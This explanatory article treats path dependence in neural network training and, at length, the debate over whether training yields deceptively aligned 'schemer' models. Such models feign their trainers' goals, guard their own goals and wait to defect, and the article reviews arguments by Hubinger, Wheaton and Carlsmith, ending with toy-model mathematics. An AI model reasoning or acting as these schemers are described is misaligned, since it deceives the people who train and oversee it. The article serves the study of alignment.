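# Path dependence in training: how what a neural network has already learned shapes what it can learn next

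## What path dependence in training means

Path dependence in training is the degree to which the result of training a neural network depends on the route training took, rather than only on the network's architecture, the total data and the objective. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. Training changes those settings a little at a time, and each change builds on the earlier ones. When path dependence is high, a small difference early in training can lead to a finished network that behaves differently in new situations. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, compares this to the butterfly effect. When path dependence is low, the architecture, data and objective largely determine the outcome. AI safety researchers took up the distinction partly because it bears on deceptive alignment, in which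 a model behaves as its trainers want because it expects this to protect different goals of its own. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) assesses that likelihood separately for high and low path dependence.

### How a network is trained

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Its adjustable settings are its weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network did on a batch of examples: in text prediction, it is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, one step is

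θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; bₜ)

where θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, bₜ for the batch, η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The gradient depends on the current weights, so the same batch can move two different networks in different directions.

The order of batches matters because each gradient is computed at the weights the previous step produced. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights θ, let η be the step size, and let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. A step on batch 1 followed by one on batch 2 ends at approximately θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁. In the opposite order the last term is η²H₁g₂, so the two endpoints differ by about η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂). This gap is tiny when the step size is small, and later training would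 close it if the loss surface were a single bowl. But a network's loss surface has many valleys, and near the ridge between two of them, a tiny gap can determine which one training descends into.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, survey this and the other ways a training run carries its history. One is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The widely used AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and discounts them by a factor β at each step, so a gradient's influence on an average halves after log 0.5 / log β steps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) records the settings for a replication of the later stages of OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. With those settings, the longer-lived average has a half-life of about 14 steps in one stage (β = 0.95) and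 about 690 in the next (β = 0.999). The first stage of that model's training ran to 1,907,359 steps, so over a whole run the history that matters is stored in the weights.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also define memory formally. Training has memory relative to the current weights and batch if, given those, earlier history still changes the probabilities of the next update. If the description also includes the optimiser's averages, the state of the data sampler and any other stored state, then by definition earlier history makes no further difference. The past affects training only through the state it left behind, so one can study path dependence by examining the present network and training it further.

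A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. Researchers can use it to inspect the network or start a new branch of training.

Developers train language models in stages, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Mid-training uses a smaller, more specialised mixture of data, often heavy in code and mathematics. The term had no standard definition until recently; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposes defining it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training turns the model into an assistant or a reasoner. It commonly consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates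 example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers; and reinforcement learning (RL), which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely.

Pretraining is much larger than the stages that follow it. The base models in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts they can handle. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of mid-training, and they released a checkpoint from every major stage. In both cases mid-training is less than 2 per cent of the size of pretraining. If a short late stage greatly changes a model's abilities, it may well be drawing on mechanisms the model learned in pretraining, but we cannot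 establish that from token counts alone.

### Features, circuits and tests of cause

When a network processes an input, its internal units take on values called activations. A feature is a pattern in those activations that tracks some property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In language models, the parts are often attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) defines a circuit more narrowly, as a set of attention-head functions that are all necessary for a capability.

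Researchers intervene on a network to test whether it uses a feature, because finding the feature does not show this. In ablation, they switch off a part of the network by setting its activations to zero or to their average, then measure what the network can no longer do. In patching, they replace a part's activations with those from another input or another model. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the same sentence about Poland with "Warsaw". If copying one attention head's activations from the Polish run into the French run changes the answer to "Warsaw", that head carries information about the country. Both methods can mislead. Ablation can exaggerate a part's importance by pushing the network into states it never normally enters, or hide that importance if a backup part takes over. A claim that training reused an old circuit for a new function needs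 interventional evidence that the old part contributes to both the old and new functions, since a resemblance between the circuits for the two functions is weaker evidence.

### What a network can represent and what training can reach

A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it. The function is reachable if training a given starting network produces such a setting within a stated amount of data and number of steps. The standard example is parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A large enough feed-forward network can compute any function from bit strings to a single bit (*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, 2026), but gradient descent may fail to find the weights. The same paper describes a hand-built solution to parity for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but the solution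 relies on design choices that standard gradient training cannot use.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers a reason for the gap. When inputs are long enough, there are almost surely many strings for which flipping any single bit leaves a randomly initialised transformer's output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, since every flip changes the answer. The paper concludes that transformers provably cannot learn parity once inputs are long enough.

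Composed functions, in which the answer to one lookup becomes the question for the next, are a similar case. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls them surprisingly easy to express in transformers but reviews repeated failures to learn them by gradient methods. It also cautions that most theoretical hardness results cover only the worst function in a class, and that contrived initial conditions can make a single fixed function provably learnable. This caution matters more for path dependence than the hardness does, because a function that can't be learned from one starting network may be learnable from another. In a staged pipeline, the earlier stages supply the starting network for the later ones.

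### Hebbar and Hubinger's definition

The discussion in AI safety mostly starts from a post of 2022. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined path dependence as how strongly a model's behaviour responds to "the details of the training process and training dynamics". This is somewhat wider than dependence on the route alone, because two laboratories' implementations can differ in ways that change the procedure itself. They had behaviour outside the training distribution particularly in mind, where two models with the same loss have the most room to differ. (The phrase also has narrower technical uses. In *Mode Dynamics* (2026) it concerns whether the effect of a fixed component of learning shifts as the weights move along one recorded run, with no comparison between alternative routes.)

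Hebbar and Hubinger's central example is a diagram with four features. Feature A makes C more likely to develop later, feature B does the same for D, and C and D exclude each other. Training can therefore end in either of two states, and an early intervention that speeds up A relative to B can determine which one. Hebbar and Hubinger suppose that C goes with corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and D with deceptive alignment. Someone who found C or D in the second-to-last phase could then reliably predict which state the final model would be in. A route from one end state to the other might exist, but training stops before the network takes it.

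Two contrasting diagrams show low path dependence. In one, the order of learning makes no difference, so speeding up A does not change the final result. The other looks like the four-feature case until late in training, when a new component E arises and destroys both C and D. Any safety property that came with C then disappears, even though it had looked stable.

Hebbar and Hubinger mention two mechanisms that can make path dependence high. Early features can remove the gradient that would have built their rivals, and some solutions need long serial computations whose parts are useless on their own. *The Kinetics of Training* gives a concrete case of the second mechanism, in which a capability needs several heads together and a partial set doesn't reduce the loss. Training then doesn't push the heads to form the set, whereas parts that are useful on their own form early. The factors that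 suggest low path dependence are abrupt late reorganisations that wipe out early circuits, solutions so strongly favoured that training reaches them by any route, and the abundance of low-loss paths between seemingly different solutions.

Hebbar and Hubinger then split the idea into eight properties. The last concerns inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

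| Property | What a researcher would examine | Sign of high path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | Final models from different seeds | Generalisation or internals differ |
| B. Sensitivity to setup | Models from two laboratories with the same broad approach but different details | Behaviour or internals differ |
| C. Distinct clusters | Whether differing models form a spectrum or a few types | A few discrete types |
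| D. Stability of clusters | Small and large pushes on the weights during training | Small pushes decay; a large one moves the network to another type for good |
| E. Predictive power of the mid-training model | A forecast of the final model from a pause halfway | The forecast holds |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | A few special examples, or a little adversarial training or human feedback, early on | The final model changes |
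| G. Survival of circuits | Early circuits, followed to the end | They stay in use |
| H. Closed-form inductive bias | Whether a static rule, such as counting a circuit's parts, picks the solution that training favours | No static rule works; one must reason through the order of learning |

They suspected that a "general factor" runs through all eight, and said plainly that this was a hypothesis without proof.

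### How the properties come apart

There are good reasons to doubt that one factor governs all these properties. Properties D and F already conflict, because the more stable the clusters are, the more early nudges will decay. A single scale of path dependence also assumes that when either consistency over time or consistency between runs is high, the other is low. Hebbar and Hubinger themselves questioned this assumption and left open whether it holds. A training process that built the same circuits in the same order in every run, and kept them, would be high on both kinds of consistency.

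In the comments under the post, one commenter was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures because training results replicate so well. Another offered to take the other side of the bet and described a toy network, two layers deep and 500 neurons wide. The network learned a different boundary between the classes depending on whether it was trained with a penalty on large weights. Applying the penalty for only about the first 100 steps also affected the boundary, and the effect persisted for at least 5,000 steps.

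The second commenter argued more generally that replication across seeds is weak evidence about the effects of deliberate nudges. Even if only one in 10¹⁵ random starts ended in a different state, the commenter reasoned, producing that outcome on purpose would take about 50 bits of selection, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and a brief, simple change to training can supply that much. Someone replied that they agreed, but would not call the process path dependent if the route makes no difference across the runs that training would normally produce.

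So the dispute is largely about words, but the two usages suit different purposes. Variance across seeds is enough for someone who wants to know whether an ordinary rerun will give the same model. Someone worried about safety needs the wider usage, because developers and attackers choose their interventions rather than drawing them at random from the distribution of seeds. Agreement across twenty seeds is no evidence that twenty well-chosen early interventions would fail to change the outcome.

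Training order can also leave two networks with different internals even when their accuracy is nearly the same. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits, starting both networks in each pair from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same balanced mixture in the same batches. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks scored at least 97 per cent and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their internals still differed by 0.139 on a scale where zero means perfect agreement on a standard similarity measure, and they disagreed on about 3 per cent of predictions. In a further five pairs, the internal difference had not faded after 50,000 shared updates.

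It is less clear how much this difference matters. Mutlu trained simple classifiers on the two sets of internals, and with 500 labelled examples per digit they performed almost equally well, so both sets still contained the information the task needs. The networks are also tiny. Because the tests used the same kind of images as the training, they don't show whether such a difference would affect behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which was Hebbar and Hubinger's main concern.

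Models of many sizes form induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text) at around the same point in training, which Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, counted as evidence against path dependence. He added that, in his informal experience, the exact way a model encodes word positions strongly affects when these heads form. The same circuit can therefore form reliably even though its timing depends on the setup. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) suggests that each feature may have its own window in which data order has the most influence. Its model settled on the main frequency of its solution within three epochs (passes through the data), but it learned only one representation, so the experiment cannot distinguish a window for each feature from one early window for the whole network. If each feature does have its own window, "early" in property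 F means early in a feature's development, and an audit confined to the start of training would miss most of these windows.

Another commenter, RobertKirk, objected to speaking of a high or low path-dependence "world", because some training processes may be highly path dependent and others hardly so, and a developer could choose between them. Hubinger agreed. Path dependence seems best understood as describing a particular training process and a chosen property of the resulting model, so a single figure for neural networks in general would mean little.

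### Three questions for the evidence

To test whether training runs end alike, researchers repeat training with different seeds and compare the finished models. How much variation they find depends heavily on what they compare. It is harder to show that two models are the same than that they differ because, as RobertKirk pointed out, they would have to be equivalent on practically all inputs.

Training models on the same data in different sequences tests whether order matters. The sequences should preferably share a final phase, since otherwise the most recent data dominates. This test is harder to run in reinforcement learning, where the model's own outputs become part of its training data, so a different training path also produces different data. One commenter on the 2022 post expected most safety-relevant path dependence to come from that feedback.

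To find out what a network can learn from its current state, researchers can branch from different checkpoints, give each branch the same further training, and measure which functions it acquires and how fast. Unlike the other two comparisons, this one bears directly on whether a developer can install a mechanism, keep one out, or remove one so thoroughly that the network must relearn it from scratch.

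## Why alignment researchers care about the route

During training, a deceptively aligned model behaves just like an aligned one, because both do what the trainers reward. A developer therefore can't tell them apart by testing behaviour on the training tasks. Which one emerges depends on the inductive bias of the training process. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, Hubinger tried to work out which one that bias favours. Researchers understood inductive bias poorly, so he argued the case twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low. He leaned slightly towards thinking that path dependence is low, but concluded that gradient descent would by default produce deceptive models in both cases.

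Both versions assume training so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Hubinger's example is an agent trained to collect a gold coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, and Hubinger imagines trainers who keep finding and correcting such mistakes until none remain. Three kinds of model could do well in such training. An internally aligned model has the trainers' objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the trainers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has some other goal and only pretends to share the trainers' objective.

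### Hubinger's argument when the route matters

For the high path-dependence case, Hubinger asks how many changes to the network each kind of model requires and how much each change improves performance. His route to deception has four premises:

1. Early in training, the model acquires a proxy goal, meaning something that usually goes along with what the trainers reward, such as reaching the right of the screen.
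2. The model comes to understand its own training, and what the trainers want, while its proxy goal is still inaccurate.
3. Turning the proxy into a long-term goal is then an easier way to improve performance than replacing it with the trainers' objective.
4. Once the model cooperates for the sake of a long-term goal, further training leaves that goal as it is.

Hubinger argues for the second premise from diminishing returns. Once a rough proxy earns most of the available reward, the model gains more from better knowledge of the world than from a slightly better proxy. The two improve together, so the proxy will probably still be flawed when the model learns about its own training. He makes an exception for simple objectives such as predicting text, which a model might adopt accurately early in training.

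At that point the model has learned more about the trainers' objective than its goal reflects, and gradient descent can improve performance by connecting the goal to what the model has learned. One way is to replace the proxy with a pointer to the model's own representation of the objective, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But a pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways. Hubinger compares a model with a wrong pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. If it sees a human first, it keeps following the human, however much it later learns about mothers. Each such error lowers performance, and gradient descent may need many steps to remove them all.

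In the deceptive alternative, the model keeps its proxy goal but pursues it over a longer period. A model that sought gold coins in the current game now seeks them indefinitely. If it understands training, it can work out that it should do exactly what the trainers want for now and collect its coins later. This one change makes it use everything it knows about the training objective. It would then perform equally well whether its goal was coins, stamps or paperclips, so the gradient no longer favours one goal over another. The model keeps whatever proxy it happened to learn early on, and Hubinger describes the goal as having crystallised.

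### Would a proxy goal come first?

In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton accepts that order is crucial but argues that the dangerous order is very unlikely. Wheaton considers a language model that developers pretrain on text and then fine-tune with human feedback to follow instructions within ethical limits. To scheme, the model would need goals that reach beyond the current episode (the stretch of behaviour scored in training), a concept of what the trainers want, and situational awareness, the understanding that it is a model in training. A pretrained model already has concepts of following instructions and of ethics, but almost certainly no dangerous goals. When fine-tuning starts to give it goals, the model already has the concepts it needs, so there is no reason for gradient descent to build a separate proxy.

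That concept will be imperfect, but Wheaton argues that training will correct it. If the model's goal is its own flawed concept of what the trainers want, it has no more accurate concept to compare this with, so it can't knowingly pretend. When the flawed concept leads to a bad answer, the gradient improves the concept, and the goal improves with it. By contrast, a model whose goal is to make paperclips represents the trainers' wishes separately from that goal, so it can act on their wishes while keeping its goal.

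Wheaton also doubts that gradient descent would produce the ingredients of scheming together. Scheming requires both situational awareness and long-term goals. As a simplified illustration (the formula is not Wheaton's), suppose that scheming raises reward by a × h, where a is the model's situational awareness and h is how far its goals reach beyond the episode. The slope with respect to a is h, and the slope with respect to h is a. If a and h both start at zero, both slopes are zero and the gradient doesn't push towards either. Wheaton even expects the gradient to push against longer horizons, because a goal that reaches only slightly further would not make scheming worthwhile and would compete with earning reward now.

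This works only if neither ingredient develops independently, and both might. Hubinger argued that a model acting in the world needs to understand its own situation to plan well. A later comment under his talk cites recent work on models' awareness of evaluations as support. Wheaton himself expects developers to deliberately train models for long-term goals, though only after training them on shorter-term ones. The argument therefore works only if the model's goal settles on the right concept during that earlier period.

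A model can also have a concept without adopting it as its goal. If human raters consistently reward flattering answers, "what the raters approve of" fits the reward better than "what the raters ought to want", and a pretrained model has both concepts. Wheaton's essay excludes models that pursue reward directly, because their compliance in training doesn't serve a later aim. The estimate of less than 1 per cent therefore covers one failure and not the other ways a model could come to manipulate people.

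Much of this disagreement comes from the kind of training each author pictures. Hubinger's main example is a game-playing agent that learns its goals and its knowledge of the world at the same time. Wheaton starts from a model pretrained on a large part of the internet, and restricts the argument to fields where such data exist, which may exclude robotics. Hubinger guessed that pretraining on text alone would not produce deception, though he thought fine-tuning might. For current language models, Wheaton's order seems more natural up to the start of post-training. After that, whether that order holds depends on how quickly the goal becomes accurate.

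### Can small steps produce a schemer?

Joe Carlsmith examined the third premise in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). In the section *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, he points out that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) cannot jump from one goal to another, because each tiny change must improve reward. Hubinger's example removes the time limit on the desire for gold coins in a single step. In practice, the model would have to pass through intermediate states in which it cares about coins a little beyond the current episode, and it isn't clear that those states earn more reward than the original. The difficulty grows if scheming also needs new machinery for long-range planning. Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection but doesn't think it decisive, because a network has so many weights that a gradual route may exist.

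Even if such a route exists, it is unclear whether a schemer would be the nearest model with full reward. Many goals would motivate scheming if the model held them for the long term, so one of them is probably close to whatever goal the model has. But earlier training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal. Carlsmith imagines a model that has learned to collect round gold things when its trainers wanted gold coins. Correcting "round gold things" to "gold coins" looks like at least as small a change as extending the goal over all time. A commenter under Hubinger's talk reached a similar view by arguing that, if the model already represents the trainers' objective in full, making that objective its goal may be just as easy as making it a schemer, and would require less long-range planning.

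In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith also considers a simpler story in which gradient descent never has to turn the model into a schemer. The model develops a goal that reaches beyond the episode for some unrelated reason, and once it understands its situation, that goal gives it a motive to scheme. It is hard to explain why training would produce such a goal without rewarding it. Developers could also train against the goal before the model becomes situationally aware. But they might not think of every goal to test for, they might not know when the model becomes aware, and it may already be close to awareness after pretraining. Carlsmith takes both stories seriously.

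The fourth premise, crystallisation, is also open to doubt. *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another section of Carlsmith's report, gives the reasoning behind it, which is that once a model aims at reward for any reason, its goal is already about as good as the reward signal can make it. In a talk in February 2024, Carlsmith challenged this with a thought experiment in which someone agrees to stack bricks for a million years, meaning to give the pay to malaria prevention, while a machine adjusts their brain after every brick. They may come out still caring about malaria or caring about bricks instead. Crystallisation needs a goal that stays separate from the skills training keeps reshaping, and no one can establish by argument that a network is built that way. Hubinger himself noted that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, is an exception because it would keep acting on the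 goal.

### Does the argument need path dependence?

One commenter under Hubinger's talk asked whether his high path-dependence case involves path dependence at all. The commenter read the argument as assuming that every step lowers the loss over the whole training set and that training never moves between states of equal loss. Under those assumptions, reordering the same data would not change the updates, though different data could still produce a different model.

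The comment identifies a real gap. Hubinger introduced high path dependence as the case where separate runs can end in very different models, but his route to deception doesn't require runs to differ. If models always learn proxies first, and proxies are always easier to extend than to replace, every run ends in deception. His argument instead requires persistence, meaning that the model's state when it comes to understand its training determines which change comes next, and nothing later undoes that change. Repeating a run with many seeds would not test this, but following one run over time might.

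Carlsmith observes that discussions of scheming usually assume that a schemer appears early in training and then prevents further training from changing its goals. But gradient descent might favour one kind of model so strongly that, given enough training, it produces that kind from any starting point. It could then produce a schemer first and gradually turn it into a model that simply seeks reward, because scheming takes extra computation. It could also turn a reward-seeking model into a schemer, because a schemer can have a simpler goal. In either case, the early history would not matter.

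### When only the finished model counts

Hubinger's low path-dependence case rests on two parts of the inductive bias. Simplicity concerns how much information it takes to specify the model's algorithm in its weights. Speed concerns how much computation the algorithm needs each time it runs. He divides the complexity of a model into three terms:

C(model) = C(knowledge of the world) + C(planning) + C(goal)

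Every model that does well needs roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so the models' complexity differs only in how they specify their goals. An internally aligned model has to specify the trainers' whole objective, and a corrigibly aligned model has to specify a pointer that correctly identifies it. A deceptive model needs only some long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. If the trainers' objective becomes more complicated, so do the first two specifications, but the deceptive model's goal can stay the same. Simplicity therefore favours deception, at least when the objective is complicated enough.

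Another commenter objected that this leaves out part of what the deceptive model must contain. To imitate an aligned model, it must represent the trainers' objective somewhere in its knowledge of the world. An aligned model can use that same representation, so its goal need only refer to it. Carlsmith argues similarly that all the candidate models already represent human values, so a deceptive model can be simpler only in what its goal points at, and the difference may be small. This seems a strong reply to the three-term argument, because Hubinger starts by assuming that every surviving model fully understands what the trainers want.

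Favouring speed in training works against deception, since a schemer has to reason from its own goal to cooperation on every task. Hubinger doubted that this would help much. He cited a translation experiment in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data did worst on new data, and inferred that developers who want capable models won't select strongly for speed. But the number of weights is only a rough measure of the amount of reasoning, and a commenter noted that limited computing power should still favour the faster of two models that generalise equally well. Carlsmith thinks speed matters much more. A schemer must also watch for chances to defect and keep its story consistent, and he thinks the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal.

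Carlsmith and Hubinger draw opposite conclusions from low path dependence. Carlsmith thinks it would be good news, because training would probably end up with a model that doesn't scheme. Hubinger thinks deception would still be the default. They disagree about the relative size of two disadvantages, neither of which they measured.

Their probabilities differ widely too. Hubinger put the chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive alignment at about 90 per cent, if developers kept scaling it up. He put the chance of deceptively aligned language models at about 30 per cent if language modelling is the first route to transformative AI, and asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. For a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level, Carlsmith estimated the chance at 25 per cent in the report and about 20 per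 cent by the time of the talk. These figures and Wheaton's depend on different conditions, so they aren't directly comparable.

The arguments are more useful for deciding what to measure: whether a model accurately understands what its trainers want before it forms stable goals, whether a slightly longer time horizon earns it more reward, and whether a goal survives long training on something else. Reasoning from plausible premises can't settle any of these questions. Carlsmith calls the matter empirical and recommends studying the ingredients of scheming separately, because a model with only one of them has no motive to mislead researchers.

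### What developers could rely on

The level of path dependence would matter to developers even if deceptive alignment never occurred. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Hebbar and Hubinger, is mostly agnostic about that level but describes its practical consequences. Suppose researchers can read a model's goals halfway through training, when it is less capable and easier to inspect, but not at the end. If path dependence is high, their findings will probably still hold for the finished model, but a late reorganisation would make the check worthless. Hubinger adds that early inspection also helps because a model that has not yet become deceptive isn't trying to hide anything.

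The same continuity affects how a model behaves once it takes on tasks its trainers can't judge. Hebbar and Hubinger describe AIs that learn to run a factory and later become capable enough to hack the internet for more computing power, and a question-answering model whose honesty researchers can confirm only while its intelligence is below some threshold. In both cases, people would be relying on a property they could check in the weaker model to carry over to the stronger one.

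An early intervention might not last, even where an early check stays valid. Adversarial training halfway through could build what Hebbar and Hubinger call "shallow patches", which sit outside the main workings of the model and disappear as training continues. Hubinger expected that if developers caught a model being deceptive late in training and trained it to stop, it would probably become more careful about when to defect, because that takes a smaller change than replacing its goals.

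Path dependence also affects how closely one laboratory must copy another's training procedure for a safety result to carry over. If path dependence is high, two companies following similar recipes could end up with models that differ in alignment, so a safety result from one might not hold for the other unless it copied the procedure exactly. Hebbar and Hubinger mention a possible safeguard. If alignment and capability depend on the same details, a careless copy would damage both, and the second company would probably notice. Low path dependence would make results easier to transfer, although similar recipes would then reproduce the same faults. It would also help researchers who want to build a preference into training, such as one for small circuits, because the order of learning would interfere less.

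Neither high nor low path dependence is safer in every respect. When early properties persist, early mistakes persist too, including any goal that Hubinger's crystallised model picked up by accident.

### Repairing models after training

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers mostly treat models as finished objects. When a model misbehaves, researchers ask what further training would remove the behaviour, but seldom ask why it developed. The paper calls this habit "fix it in post", after the film-making practice of leaving problems to post-production. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

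The paper also cites evidence that safety fine-tuning can fail after further fine-tuning on harmless data, or when a user puts a request in the past tense. Biderman and colleagues want a science of training that can predict a model's properties before a run finishes, then redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce chosen properties. Researchers can already predict the loss fairly well. Specific behaviours are harder to predict, but Biderman and colleagues report some success with verbatim memorisation of training text. Partly trained checkpoints of a model predict what it will finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do. This is a modest example of the halfway check Hebbar and Hubinger had in mind, although the researchers who tried it judged it insufficient for predicting which particular passages a model would memorise.

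There is still a good case for repairing models after training, because repeating pretraining for every fault would cost far more than fine-tuning, and some faults appear only when people use the model. Biderman and colleagues accept that current engineering has had undeniable success and that short-term repairs are often necessary, and they want the study of training to supplement them. That study has far to go, as their own list of open problems shows. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in a given profession as often as they actually work in it. Matching that proportion in the training data is not enough. According to the paper, no existing training method produces the desired result, and a developer who has to ship a product this year can't wait for one.

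The failures of safety fine-tuning are also weaker evidence for early intervention than they seem. They show that late corrections can fail, but an early one might fail just as easily or disappear before training ends. To compare the two fairly, researchers would make the same correction early in one run and late in another, then put both models through the same further training and attacks. If path dependence is low for the behaviour, the early correction will have worn off by then, and correcting the finished model will have been the better choice.

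## Mathematical results on what gradient descent can reach

A network with two weights is small enough to solve exactly, and it already shows how training can leave two networks with identical behaviour and very different prospects. The network multiplies its input x by one weight and then by another, so its output is w₁w₂x. Suppose it should learn to copy its input. The product w₁w₂ should then be 1, and the loss is

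L = ½(1 − w₁w₂)²

Many pairs of weights bring this loss to zero, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1). Which pair training finds depends on the starting weights.

### The same function with different weights

The reason is easiest to see in gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Each weight then moves at a speed set by the slope of the loss:

dw₁/dt = (1 − w₁w₂)w₂

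dw₂/dt = (1 − w₁w₂)w₁

Multiplying the equation for w₁ by 2w₁ and the equation for w₂ by 2w₂ turns the left-hand sides into the rates of change of w₁² and w₂², and makes both right-hand sides equal to 2w₁w₂(1 − w₁w₂). The two squares therefore change at the same rate, so the difference w₁² − w₂² keeps its initial value throughout training.

One network, the balanced one, starts at (0.1, 0.1). Its difference is zero, so its weights stay equal and training ends at (1, 1). Another, the lopsided one, starts at (2, 0.1), with a difference of 3.99. Its training ends at about (2.06, 0.49), the only pair of positive weights with that difference and a product of 1. After training, both networks copy every input perfectly, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them.

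If the target then changes from 1 to −1, the networks must learn to reverse the sign of their input. In the lopsided network, the large w₁ makes w₂ decrease quickly. w₂ passes through zero while w₁ is still about 2, and training ends at (2.06, −0.49), which solves the new task. In the balanced network, both weights shrink together towards (0, 0). The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both slopes vanish there and training stalls with a loss of ½. The balanced network can represent the new function, for example with weights (1, −1), but gradient flow from (1, 1) never reaches a solution.

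A tiny difference between the two weights is enough to end the stall, because (0, 0) is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but decreases in some directions. Near the saddle, the difference grows exponentially and moves the network away. Suppose the balanced network starts its new task at (1.000001, 1), and time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The balanced network takes about 15 units of time to bring the loss below 0.005, while the lopsided network takes about 0.7. At a step size of 0.01, that is roughly 1,500 steps against 70. The balanced network's history therefore makes it about twenty times slower to reach the new function, but doesn't prevent it from getting there. The sign of the difference also determines whether it ends at (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

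Similar laws hold for larger networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proved that, for every hidden neuron, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared size of the incoming weights and that of the outgoing weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, gives the matrix version of this result for networks without nonlinearities. So under gradient flow, at least one quantity per hidden neuron has the same value after training as it had at initialization.

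### How steps and noise erase the record

Real training takes steps of finite size, so the law no longer holds exactly. If r is the network's current error (the target minus w₁w₂), one step of size η multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²r². Each step therefore shrinks the difference slightly while the network still makes errors. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, studied this two-weight model and found that the shrinking pulls training towards balanced weights. With small steps and clean labels, the shrinking stops once the error reaches zero. Noise in the labels keeps the error from settling at zero, so the difference continues to shrink after the network has learned its task.

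With a step size of 0.01 and label noise of variance 1, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. After about 69,000 steps, the lopsided network's difference has fallen from 3.99 to about 0.004 and its weights are close to (1, 1), although it still computes the same function apart from small fluctuations. If the target then changed to −1, with clean labels, the network would need about 770 steps to learn it, compared with 70 earlier. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how fast they learn something new.

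*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) derived the general rule. When a network computes its gradients from small random batches, the difference decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. A penalty on large weights makes it decay faster. In the paper's simulations of the two-weight model, the difference stayed constant under noiseless gradient descent, fell to zero with random batches, and diverged when independent noise was added to the weights. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a wider set of symmetries. Noiseless gradient descent ends at solutions that depend strongly on the initial weights, while stochastic gradient descent ends at solutions that do not. Arguments based on gradient flow will therefore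 tend to overstate how long this kind of dependence on earlier weights lasts.

The balanced network stays stalled unless a gap opens between its two weights, and only noise that acts on each weight separately can open one. Noise from batches or labels reaches both weights through the same error r, so if the weights are exactly equal, their updates are equal too, and they stay equal however noisy the data. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) uses the term "invariant set" for a region like this, where a run that starts inside stays inside. Data noise can even shrink existing differences. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) found that noisy labels drew the neurons of a two-neuron network towards becoming identical.

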